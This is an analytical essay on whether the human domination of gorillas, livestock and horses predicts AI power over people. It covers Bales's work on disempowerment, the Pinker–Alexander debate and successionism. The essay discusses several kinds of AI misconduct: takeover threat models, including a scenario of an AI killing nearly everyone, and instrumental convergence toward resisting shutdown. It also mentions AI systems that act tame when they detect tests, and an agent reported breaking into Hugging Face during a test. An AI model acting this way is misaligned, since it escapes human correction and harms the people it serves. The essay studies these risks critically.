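Even if governments agreed to slow AI down, people might one day share the planet with machines far more capable than they are. That has never happened before, so writers look for a precedent, usually in what people have done to other animals.

### From Butler to the gorilla problem

Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made this comparison in June 1863 in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper called "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals because people kept improving them, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well, since they would need people to feed and repair them. He still called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible,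 people's servitude had begun. The letter was partly a joke, but Kaczynski later made the same point about dependence seriously.

Alan Turing cited Butler in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk the same year, he remarked that pigs or rats could in theory replace people too, but that nobody worries about this because the animals haven't become much cleverer.

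In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the "gorilla problem" because the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and gorillas' survival now depends largely on what humans do. Elon Musk said in a 2015 radio interview that people would be lucky to end up like pet Labradors.

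As an argument from analogy, the comparison runs as follows:

1. People control the fate of gorillas because they are more capable than gorillas.
2. AI systems will be more capable than people.
3. AI systems will therefore control the fate of people.

Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects to the version of the gorilla argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave on American radio in 2015. The article's objection is that the gorilla illustrates helplessness, but anyone using it still has to explain what a machine could do and how that would give it power over people who resist. This is a fair demand, and the best way to meet it is to ask how people gained power over gorillas.

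### Why people have power over gorillas

Individual intelligence explains less of humans' displacement of other species than one might expect. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. Both groups got about 68 per cent right on tests about space, quantities and causes, but on tests of learning from others and reading their intentions, the children got 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at arithmetic largely because other people taught them.

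People can be helpless without the right teachers. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in 1861 at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well because they knew how to find and prepare the local food. The one member of their party who survived there did so because the Yandruwandha took him in.

People have had brains of roughly today's size for some 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they had little effect on gorillas. People now threaten gorillas with rifles, logging roads and farms, none of which one person could have invented alone. There are also more than 8 billion people, compared with a few million before farming began. Most of people's power over gorillas therefore comes from accumulated culture and numbers, although people needed a certain kind of intelligence to accumulate the culture.

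Both of these apply fairly well to AI. A language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it starts with knowledge that took them thousands of years to collect. A company can also run as many copies of the model as its computers can handle. AI systems might therefore outmatch people even if no single system is much cleverer than the best people, and in this respect the argument is stronger than its usual wording suggests.

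But people share their culture with AI systems, whereas gorillas can't learn to use rifles. Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford, points out in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024) that if an AI system turned against people, they could use other AI systems to resist it. They would need to know which systems would still help them, which would be difficult with systems they barely understood.

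Gorillas also suffer because people want the forests they live in. *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026), an extract from a book by the biophysicist Gregory Stock, argues that AI has no such reason to compete with people, because people need the thin, wet surface of the Earth while AI does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space. The physics is doubtful, because a vacuum insulates, so a computer there can lose heat only by radiating it. For now, data centres occupy land that people could use and take electricity from the same power grids.

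In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Scott Alexander helped write, machines compete for land. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage in which an AI system covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone because people are in the way. This outcome depends on how much building the system's goals require, since an equally intelligent system with modest goals would have no use for the icecaps.

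### What became of mammoths, gorillas, cattle and dogs

Large mammals fared worst. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing over a tonne that were alive 50,000 years ago, and only 11 of them survive (*Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, 2024). They attribute the losses mainly to human hunting, though other researchers give more weight to changes in climate. Africa lost fewer of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did, perhaps because African animals had evolved alongside people and learned to avoid them.

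Hunters can wipe out a species without intending to. Suppose hunting shrinks a population of 100,000 animals by 1 per cent a year. Someone who hunted for twenty years would see it fall by less than a fifth, but after a thousand years about four animals would be left. If AI replaces people in small steps and they lose their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, each generation might likewise notice only a slight change.

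Gorillas have survived, but their numbers depend on what people do. Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about 360,000 western lowland gorillas remained and that their numbers were falling by 2.7 per cent a year, which would halve the population in about 25 years. Mountain gorillas are rarer but increasing. In the Virunga mountains, counts rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016, because rangers guard them, vets treat them and tourists pay up to $1,500 each to spend an hour with them in Rwanda.

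One group can decide another's fate without being more intelligent. In 1991, Uganda made the Bwindi forest a national park, partly to protect its gorillas, and evicted the Batwa, who had long lived in the forest and depended on it. The Batwa were as intelligent as the officials who evicted them, but they had no legal title to the forest and no influence over the government, so they fared worse than the gorillas.

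Farm animals multiplied instead. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, some thirty times as much as all wild land mammals. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. A chicken bred for meat typically lives about six weeks, although chickens can live for more than five years. Butler thought people treated their domestic animals kindly on the whole and expected machines to treat people the same way, but he wrote before factory farming. If machines kept people because people were useful, those people would not necessarily have good lives.

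Musk's Labradors are better off. Americans keep about 90 million dogs, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association, and many live more comfortably than wolves do. But their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and when they die. Shelter Animals Count, a charity that collects shelter data, estimates that American shelters killed about 600,000 dogs and cats in 2024. A pet dog's welfare depends on finding and keeping an owner who is fond of it, and the dog has little control over either.

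The fate of a less intelligent species depends little on the size of the intelligence gap. Cattle and bison, for example, are close relatives and about equally clever, but American settlers bred cattle by the million, while hunters reduced the bison from perhaps 30 million to about 1,100 by 1889. Capability gave people power over both species, but people's aims determined how they used it. So the comparison can't show how machines would treat people, even if it shows that machines would have the power to decide.

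### Pinker's objections and Alexander's answer

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the comparison starts from a mistaken idea of intelligence. On 20 September, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, saying that such debates reward zingers more than truth. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he also stood by his claim that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous.

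Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine. He adds that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, so it can't work everything out by thinking alone.

Alexander answered that he needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, but larger models later did. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually but sees no reason for this to happen just below human ability. He cites studies that found a general factor of cognitive ability in rats and primates. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent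 of the variation in AI systems' test scores.

Alexander also recalls a 2017 spoof, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be larger than a person. Its reasoning is that size isn't a single quantity, since some people are tall and thin and others short and fat. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any reasonable measure, and Alexander thinks a machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same way. It might be worse at some tasks than at others and still do all of them better than people can.

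Alexander is more convincing than Pinker about ability. Even if every system has strengths and weaknesses, as Pinker claims, a machine could still outperform every person at the tasks it does worst. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, because a system that designs a drug in an afternoon may still have to wait ten years to learn its long-term effects. That would slow the machine down, but it wouldn't make it less capable than people, who have to wait too.

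However, the exchange does not address whether greater ability leads to power. A cruise ship is bigger than its captain, but the captain steers it, and the cleverest people rarely rule. Alexander's evidence supports the claim that AI systems will be more capable than people, but the argument also requires that they be in a position to use their abilities against people's wishes. That depends partly on what people connect them to.

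Pinker's other objection, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), is that being smart is different from wanting something. He argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved by natural selection, which is competitive, and that an artificial system need not share that history. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* complains that Pinker's talk of an "alpha-male lust for domination" misses the argument he is attacking. That argument, instrumental convergence, is that systems with very different goals may all seek money and computing power and try to avoid being switched off, because these things are useful for almost any goal.

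The animal cases support the critic, because a logging company that fells a forest harms the gorillas in it without wishing to dominate them, and may never think of them. But Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't supply the goal. The company harms the gorillas because it wants to sell timber. The danger from a machine would depend on which goals its makers gave it and how far it would go to achieve them.

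### Breeding a successor

The biggest flaw in the comparison seems to be that people choose which AI systems to build, what to reward in training and which versions to discard, while no ape chose what its descendants would be like. In *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, Rafizadeh argues that people's drives come from scarcity and tribal conflict, which machines need not have experienced, and that an AI might tend towards kindness.

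Selective breeding can change an animal's motives quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in which he let only the tamest silver foxes breed. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported that 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact by the tenth generation, and 35 per cent by the twentieth. AI developers can produce new versions of a model much faster than foxes breed, and they can change a model directly as well as select among versions.

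But the foxes didn't know what the breeders were looking for. A fox that snapped at people couldn't pretend to be tame so that it would be allowed to breed, while a capable AI system may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave the way its testers want. The breeders were also far better than the foxes at judging the result. People who select machines more capable than themselves would have neither advantage.

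Developers also control less of the outcome than the word "design" suggests. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, told Mounk in another interview that developers grow their systems instead of writing them. He mentioned a system that in some sense knew what its users wanted but did something else.

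Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, wants developers to give machines something like a mother's care for her child. Babies are an exception to the gorilla problem because they get much of what they want from someone far more capable. But mothers evolved that care because it helped their children survive, and nobody yet knows how to build it reliably into machines. A good mother also overrules her child for the child's own benefit. Most children grow up and take charge of their own lives, but adults in the care of a superintelligence might never be allowed to.

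### Trade with ants

People might also keep some power because they have something to offer. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disputed the common argument that superintelligent machines would no more trade with people than people trade with ants. She argued that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning narrow pipes or keeping other insects out of a kitchen, and people could pay them in food, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on terms. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not arise in the same form.

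Honeyguides, African birds that lead people to wild bees' nests and eat the wax after the people take the honey, support her point. In northern Mozambique, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that using a traditional call instead of other sounds raised honey-hunters' chance of being shown a nest from 16 to 54 per cent. Even this simple communication makes trade between species possible. But the partnership has faded in some areas where people can now buy sugar, although the birds find bees as well as ever.

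Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal partners. Suppose a person can translate 10 pages or check 1 contract in an hour, and an AI system can translate 100 pages or check 100 contracts. The system is better at both, but in the time it takes to translate 10 pages, it could check 10 contracts, while the person could check only one. If the person translates 10 pages in return for 5 checked contracts, she gets 5 instead of the 1 she could have checked herself, and the system's operator gets the pages for half the system time needed to translate them. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817.

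The principle guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that the weaker side will earn enough to live on. The example assumes that the number of AI systems is fixed. If the operator could run another one for 50 cents an hour, it would translate 100 pages in that hour, at half a cent a page. Nobody would pay the person more than 5 cents for an hour's work. In a ten-hour day she would earn at most 50 cents, and if food cost $5 a day she would starve. Machines might make food cheaper, but not if their operators also bid up the price of land and energy.

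This happened to working horses. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had about 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. He points out that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage no longer covered the horse's feed. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2015 that the number of horses and mules in America fell from more than 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960. The number has since recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding, so the horses that remain are closer to pets, like Musk's Labradors, than to workers.

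Brynjolfsson and McAfee also explain why people may do better. Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines that replace them, or elect governments that tax those machines, so a person who earned nothing from her work could still live well. This safeguard depends on law and politics rather than people's usefulness, so it would protect them only while they controlled the law, or while whoever controlled it chose to respect their property.

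### Whether powerful machines must mean powerless people

Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems seek and obtain great power and don't care whether people flourish. He then asks whether people must lose power as a result.

One quick argument is that people must lose power if AI systems gain it, because whatever power one side gains the other loses. Bales argues that this confuses power *over* others, the ability to make them do things, with power *to* do things. If one person has power over another, the other is under that person's power. But a researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do many things with the money she earns, and her patients also gain power because they are alive and well. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to seek power concern power to achieve goals, so a further argument is needed to show that people would lose as a result.

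Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people can no longer build good daily lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. These losses can occur separately. A mountain gorilla in a guarded park can feed and raise young much as its ancestors did, but it has no influence on whether the park still exists in fifty years. Bales imagines people in a similar position, controlling most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

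AI systems might take power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales argues that this would make sense only if the systems' abilities were in a middle range. Weaker systems couldn't take power, and much stronger ones would have little use for human workers and little to fear from human resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade. War is risky even for the winner, and people could fight back with the AI systems they still controlled, so a system might get more from people by paying them.

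Machines could harm people without any of this, by using up what people need. People harm gorillas this way, though they don't want gorillas' labour and hardly fear their anger. Bales thinks this danger depends mainly on how broad the machines' goals are. A system that advises on one share trade in the next minute needs few resources, while one that tries to make as much money as possible for ever could use almost any resource. He accepts that many systems with modest goals could together do similar damage.

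He concludes that the case for a radical loss of human power is fairly strong if machines are vastly more capable than people and have insatiable goals, but that the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. He considers the matter unsettled and guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably. Since he wrote in 2024, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that a system may go to extremes even for a limited task. The break-in doesn't show that any system seeks unlimited resources.

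Pinker is harsher about such reasoning. In remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI make long chains of abstract argument, adding one dubious assumption after another. Bales lists ten claims that bear on the question, but says they needn't all be true, since several routes lead to the same loss. The chance that all ten are true would therefore understate the danger. It would be only 11 per cent if each claim independently had an 80 per cent chance.

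### A choice that no gorilla had

One of Bales's ten claims is that people will voluntarily give AI systems a great deal of power. Gorillas never gave people power voluntarily. They could not have foreseen what people would become or agreed among themselves to prevent it. People can do both with AI, although competition between firms and states makes agreement hard. People also decide whether an AI system may run a power station, command soldiers or hold an office from which nobody can dismiss it. What happened to gorillas therefore can't show that people have to give up these decisions.

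Human displacement of other species doesn't show that people ought to hand decisions to AI systems they can no longer understand. The extinction of the mammoths is no evidence that their extinction was good, so the replacement of humans by AI isn't shown to be good by calling it the next step in evolution, as some who welcome it do. Nor does the comfort of Labradors show that people should want to live like them, since people would be giving up constitutions, science and plans for their grandchildren, which dogs never had.

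The comparison does give people a reason to keep the power to change their minds. Animals under human control have ended up in guarded parks, warm houses and cages, and the outcome has always depended on what people wanted at the time. If people later wanted something else, the animals could not hold them to the old arrangement. A country that permanently lets an AI system run its hospitals puts itself in the same position, even if the system's first decisions are excellent. It can avoid this by giving the system a limited term, such as four years, and keeping enough staff and knowledge to replace it.

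## Fear of obsolescence and the acceptance of replacement

People use "fear of becoming obsolete" to describe four different fears, only some of which are reasons to keep a decision in human hands. A radiologist whose hospital buys a system that reads scans better than she does may fear losing her salary, her place among the few people who can do something difficult, and her influence over decisions, both in the hospital and as a citizen. She may also fear that AI will go so badly wrong that she and everyone else will die.

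### Income, mastery, a say and survival

Of the things people lose when AI replaces them, income is the easiest to restore. Suppose a country's national income is 100, of which wages make up 60. AI then takes over all the work and doubles national income to 200. A 30 per cent tax on that income would raise 60, enough to pay all the workers their old wages, and the owners of the machines would keep 140 instead of their previous 40. It is therefore better to protect a radiologist's income by taxing the owners and paying her than by making patients accept worse readings of their scans.

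Money can't replace a say in the same way, because whoever makes the payments can stop them. If a government bought every citizen's vote for $50,000 a year, most people might be better off at first. But if it later cut the payment to $5,000, they couldn't vote against the cut. George III made a somewhat similar bargain in 1760, when he gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual grant from Parliament. His successors still live in palaces, but Parliament decides what they receive.

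David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, cites kings, who started with absolute power and became figureheads, and English aristocrats, who had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution and still mostly missed out on the new wealth. People who expect to live on shares in AI companies should find this worrying, because the aristocrats owned nearly everything worth owning when the change began.

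Losing mastery is another kind of loss. Zhou describes a friend who asked Claude to optimise a tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a scripted attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game, but after a couple of days he had a new world record. The previous record holder had lost none of his knowledge, but holding a record no longer showed that someone had such knowledge. Paying him wouldn't restore what a record used to show, though it would be absurd to ban the new one for his sake. Mastery becomes a reason to keep people practising when others depend on it, as when a hospital needs doctors who can tell that its AI system is failing.

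Fear of extinction can count for or against handing a decision to an AI. Someone who expects a badly aligned system to kill everyone has a reason to refuse it power, while Alexander fears what people might do with obedient AI armies. In both cases, the choice depends on which arrangement makes the disaster less likely.

### Anders and the shame of being born

The philosopher Günther Anders described a distress about machines that neither money nor votes would cure. Anders, a German Jew who fled the Nazis and spent 14 years in exile in the United States, published *The Obsolescence of the Human* in 1956. In it he recalls a 1942 visit to an exhibition of new technology in California with a friend he calls T. During the demonstration of one complicated machine, T. lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders concluded that T. was ashamed of his clumsy, old-fashioned hands.

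Anders named the feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who made people from clay and stole fire for them. T. was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. Unlike a light bulb, T. could not be replaced with an identical copy. According to Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, Anders thought people who compared themselves with machines wanted to be repairable and replaceable too. He expected computers to make the shame worse. When someone sees a computer working for the first time, he wrote, "the machine half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". In a passage reproduced in *Promethean Shame* (2026), the writer Nicholas Carr finds this one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people react to generative AI.

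If Anders was right, people may hand decisions to machines because they feel inferior to them, whether or not the machines have proved good at making those decisions. His example was the Korean War, in which he said the American government took strategic decisions away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain" that could consider only what people were able to enter as data. That account is doubtful, since President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly opposing his policy. The psychological claim has mixed support. Shaw and Nave's participants adopted a chatbot's wrong answers very readily, but in many other experiments people kept their own answers when the machine was right, which people ashamed of being inferior to it would be unlikely to do.

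Anders thought the shame belonged to a wider problem, the Promethean gap, which is that people can make things whose effects they can't imagine, feel or take responsibility for. Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders's main case was the hydrogen bomb, because people can kill hundreds of thousands with one but can't mourn that many. This gap would remain even if people could follow every step of a machine's reasoning. An official might understand each line of a plan to close 200 rural hospitals and still be unable to imagine the deaths. Leaving the decision with her wouldn't help, so Anders's argument is as much an objection to people making very large decisions as to machines making them.

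Dawsey, who writes as a socialist, objects that Anders blames machines for what capitalism does with them. When a company replaces its translators with software, the translators become obsolete in a way the owner doesn't. The objection is right about income and mostly right about power. But the owner may feel just as slow and stupid next to the software as the translators do, so the objection is weaker against what Anders wrote about shame. Anders probably didn't think many people envied light bulbs, either. He exaggerated on purpose, as *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* notes.

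### Bostrom's solved world

Even if people stopped comparing themselves with machines, they might still wonder what to do all day. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that people have built superintelligence safely, used it well, and reached what he calls a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) calls this the existentialist threat from superintelligence, as opposed to the existential one.

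Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. In a shallowly redundant society, people have no jobs but can still do useful things for themselves, much as pensioners do now, such as going to the gym to stay fit. In a deeply redundant society, they wouldn't need to exercise either, because, as Smith writes in a blog review, a pill or a swarm of tiny robots would give better results. They also wouldn't need to study to learn something if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their brains.

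Some purposes would survive even this. Smith points out that places at Harvard would stay scarce however rich everyone became, so people could still compete for rank. Arena's *A Solved World* lists several of Bostrom's other candidates, including honouring the traditions of one's elders and making the universe more interesting. The most useful for thinking about decisions is the "gift of purpose", in which someone needs a particular person to do something. If a man asks his sister to sing at his wedding, a robot with a better voice can't do it for her, because he wants her to be the one who sings.

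*Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, quotes a reviewer who complains that Bostrom surveys possible answers about purpose and then runs out of time. That seems fair, but the wedding song does answer the question in some cases, and lawmaking could be one of them. If the people of a town want to live under rules they made themselves, better rules from a machine won't give them what they want. The comparison is limited, though, because wedding guests can put up with a flat note, whereas a bad building code can kill people who never cared who wrote it. The town's part in lawmaking also has to be real, and it wouldn't be if a machine quietly corrected every law the council passed.

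### Chess and Go after the machines won

Machines have played chess better than people for about a generation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a phone can now beat anybody. Yet Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the growth owed a lot to the pandemic and to the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, but people evidently still wanted to play. Far more people watch Magnus Carlsen than watch the engines that could beat him. Players who secretly copy an engine's moves play better chess, but other players call it cheating because they care who found the moves.

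Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016. He said soon afterwards that the match had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and that he had to study more. In November 2019 he retired at 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had other reasons to stop, since younger Koreans had overtaken him and he had quarrelled with the professional players' association. But he told the *New York Times* in 2024 that after losing to AI he could no longer enjoy the game.

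While Lee was losing heart, other professionals were getting better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo, a program stronger than any person, choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each. They then calculated

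quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would have left a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move left 52 per cent, the player scores 97. Average quality barely changed for 66 years and then climbed steeply after 2016.

Players also became more adventurous. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their data. That move had been coming later as the stock of old games grew, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier. New moves also improved more than familiar ones, by 1.11 percentage points compared with 0.60, after allowing for who was playing and the stage of the game. New moves had previously been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones, and the difference shrank to 0.09. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply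 added up, 0.6 points a move would amount to about 18 points by move 60 against someone who still played as professionals did before 2016.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the engines' moves by dropping the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, where memorisation helps little because nearly every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before by move 21. This is good evidence that people learned something they could apply for themselves, but weaker evidence that AlphaGo caused all of the improvement, because there was no comparable group of professionals without access to engines.

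A person can become obsolete as a champion while becoming a more skilled player. Whether that consoles her depends on what she wanted from the game, and Lee seems to have wanted to be at its frontier.

However, games may be a misleading comparison in two ways. First, nobody's welfare depends on who plays Go best, so tournaments can ban engines and let people enjoy playing worse. If a hospital banned its diagnostic system for the same reason, its doctors would misread 100 more scans in every thousand, using the accuracies from the earlier scan example (95 per cent for the system and 85 per cent for the doctor). Second, games have fixed aims. Go players never had a say in what counts as winning, so they could not lose it to machines. That chess is thriving is therefore some evidence that people can live with no longer being the best at a skill, but it is not evidence about how they would live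 without a say in decisions.

### Machines as heirs

*A Solved World* also criticizes Bostrom for considering only how humans would fare. It dismisses as fantasy the idea that people with desires that evolved on the African savanna would go on ruling such a universe, and predicts that new kinds of mind will fill most of it. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good if those minds replaced people altogether.

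In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec made replacement seem attractive by describing intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. They would work for people for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while their aged parents "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people, perhaps down to the workings of individual minds. He held that a person is a pattern rather than a body, and that the pattern could run on a computer.

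Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on training machines by reward, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons for expecting this: nobody can set a single course for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will end up with the most resources and power. The last claim is much less secure than he makes it sound, since the most intelligent people seldom rule. Even if all four claims were true and showed that succession was coming, they wouldn't show that people should welcome it.

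Elon Musk has moved from dread to something like acceptance. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped people weren't just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Teslo reports that Musk now thinks it would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" if superintelligence went on to reach the stars. She has also overheard people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them.

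*The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in *Arena*, develops Musk's remark into a theory of the meaning of life. Nobody designed a finch's beak, but it has the purpose of cracking nuts, and Davis thinks humanity could have a purpose in the same sense. Carbon compounds can assemble themselves and evolve, but digital minds need somebody to build them, so carbon-based life had to come first. She concludes that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She finds this purpose grand enough to matter to the universe, but also personal, because the machines learn from nearly everything people have written, including stray internet posts.

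The finch example doesn't support her argument. Finches have strong beaks because birds that cracked more nuts left more young. Nobody's ancestors left more children by building a superintelligence, so natural selection can't have shaped people for it. Having an enormous effect also doesn't give something a purpose. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs had no purpose, even though it cleared the way for large mammals.

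Davis partly concedes that having a purpose wouldn't be enough. She cites Robert Nozick's example of people who discover that aliens bred them for food, which would explain why they exist but wouldn't make them glad of it. Her argument therefore depends on whether the superintelligence would be good. She says that being made of carbon gives people no special insight into right and wrong, and that there is no reason to assume digital minds would judge worse. But she also accepts that digital minds would have no reason to do what people want, and might destroy people out of indifference. She calls building them an act of trust, which seems accurate.

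### The human prejudice

There is a better argument for succession, which doesn't need evolution to have a plan:

1. What matters about a being is its mind, meaning what it can experience, understand and care about, not its species or what it is made of.
2. AI systems could have richer minds than people.
3. A future full of such systems could therefore be better than one full of people, and preferring people anyway is a prejudice.

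Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. The word, popularized by the philosopher Peter Singer, is meant to recall racism. The idea that species alone doesn't justify worse treatment is quite plausible. Few people would think it fine to torture an intelligent alien because it wasn't human.

Bernard Williams defended something close to Musk's old position in "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006, after his death. He argued that people may care specially about one another without first showing that they are important to the universe. The universe has no point of view from which anything is important or unimportant, so people can only start from their own. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who study humanity carefully and conclude that everything would go better without it. Some people might be convinced and help the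 aliens, but Williams thought that by then the question would be which side one was on.

Singer replied that people have asked the same question in ethnic and religious conflicts, where it usually serves to silence anyone who doubts that their side is right. This reply is strong if Williams meant that loyalty to humans settles every conflict, but much weaker against the more modest claim that people may refuse to make way for their betters. A family doesn't have to leave its house just because a happier family would get more out of it. Zhou compares loyalty to humanity with parents' love for their children, and the comparison also helps to show the limits of that loyalty. A mother may pay for her daughter's violin lessons even when the boy next door has more talent, but she may not take his food. Similarly, if AI systems turned out to have experiences, people could put their own survival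 first but would not be entitled to torment them.

The second step is weak because nobody has a test that would settle whether AI systems have experiences, or ever will. A system could talk movingly about its inner life without having one, because it learned from people who did. Bostrom warned in 2014 of a future like a Disneyland without children, full of technological wonders with nobody there to enjoy them.

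Uncertainty about whether machines have experiences doesn't quite refute the successionist, though. Suppose a universe of AI minds would be 100 times as good as a human one if the machines had experiences, and worth nothing if they didn't. Someone who multiplied that value by the chance that they had experiences would prefer the machines if she put the chance above 1 per cent. She would be wrong to compare only those two futures. The Sun is one of more than 100 billion stars in the galaxy, so machines could leave the solar system to people and lose almost nothing. People could also wait until they knew whether the machines felt anything. Even someone who cares only about the total amount of value therefore has very little to gain from humanity's disappearance, and could lose everything if she is wrong about the machines.

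Any case for replacement also has to account for the 8 billion people already alive. Creating two happy people doesn't excuse killing one, even if total happiness rises, and most people agree. Moravec's picture is gentler. He sees humans as aged parents who fade away, perhaps by having fewer children until there are none. Nobody would have to be killed, and if everyone really chose this, it would be hard to say who was wronged. Davis compares building superintelligence to the choice of immigrants who came through Ellis Island and gave up their old lives for their children's sake. But those immigrants decided for their own families and expected to be there when their children grew up, whereas a few thousand AI developers would be deciding for everyone else's families.

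A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* asks what good a moral proof against succession would do if the people who run AI laboratories didn't accept it, or if people lost influence gradually without anyone violating their rights. Refuting successionism might indeed not stop succession, which is a reason not to leave the decision to those who find the argument for it attractive.

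### Loss or wounded pride

People who are about to lose a position usually say that others will suffer for it, and sometimes they are right. One way to check is to imagine a radiologist who keeps her pay, title and office, and loses only the decision about each scan. If she would be content with that, she was worried about income or status, and the hospital can keep paying her while the system reads the scans. If she still objects, and can name a kind of patient the system will harm, her fear is evidence about the system, and the hospital should check those patients' records. If she objects but can't name anyone, she has probably lost what Lee Sedol lost. That loss is real, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision with her if that means more missed tumours.

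People who lose exclusive control over decisions can feel that they have lost their say, even when they still have one. British men made up the whole electorate until 1918, and slightly less than half of it after women won the vote on equal terms in 1928. Some men had predicted ruin, but every man could still help to vote out a government. He had lost only a privilege he should never have had. If some AI systems one day deserve a voice, people who resist merely because they have always been in charge will be in the same position as those men. But if AI systems, or whoever made them, could permanently outvote everyone else on every issue, people would no longer have a say, even if their rulers were kind.

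A king who loses his powers to a parliament loses something real, but nobody owes it back to him, because his decisions were about other people's lives. A radiologist's authority over a scan is more like the king's than a voter's, because the scan is of someone else's lungs. A patient's authority to refuse an operation is like the voter's. A hospital could therefore be right to let a better AI system replace the radiologist's judgement but wrong to let it replace the patient's.
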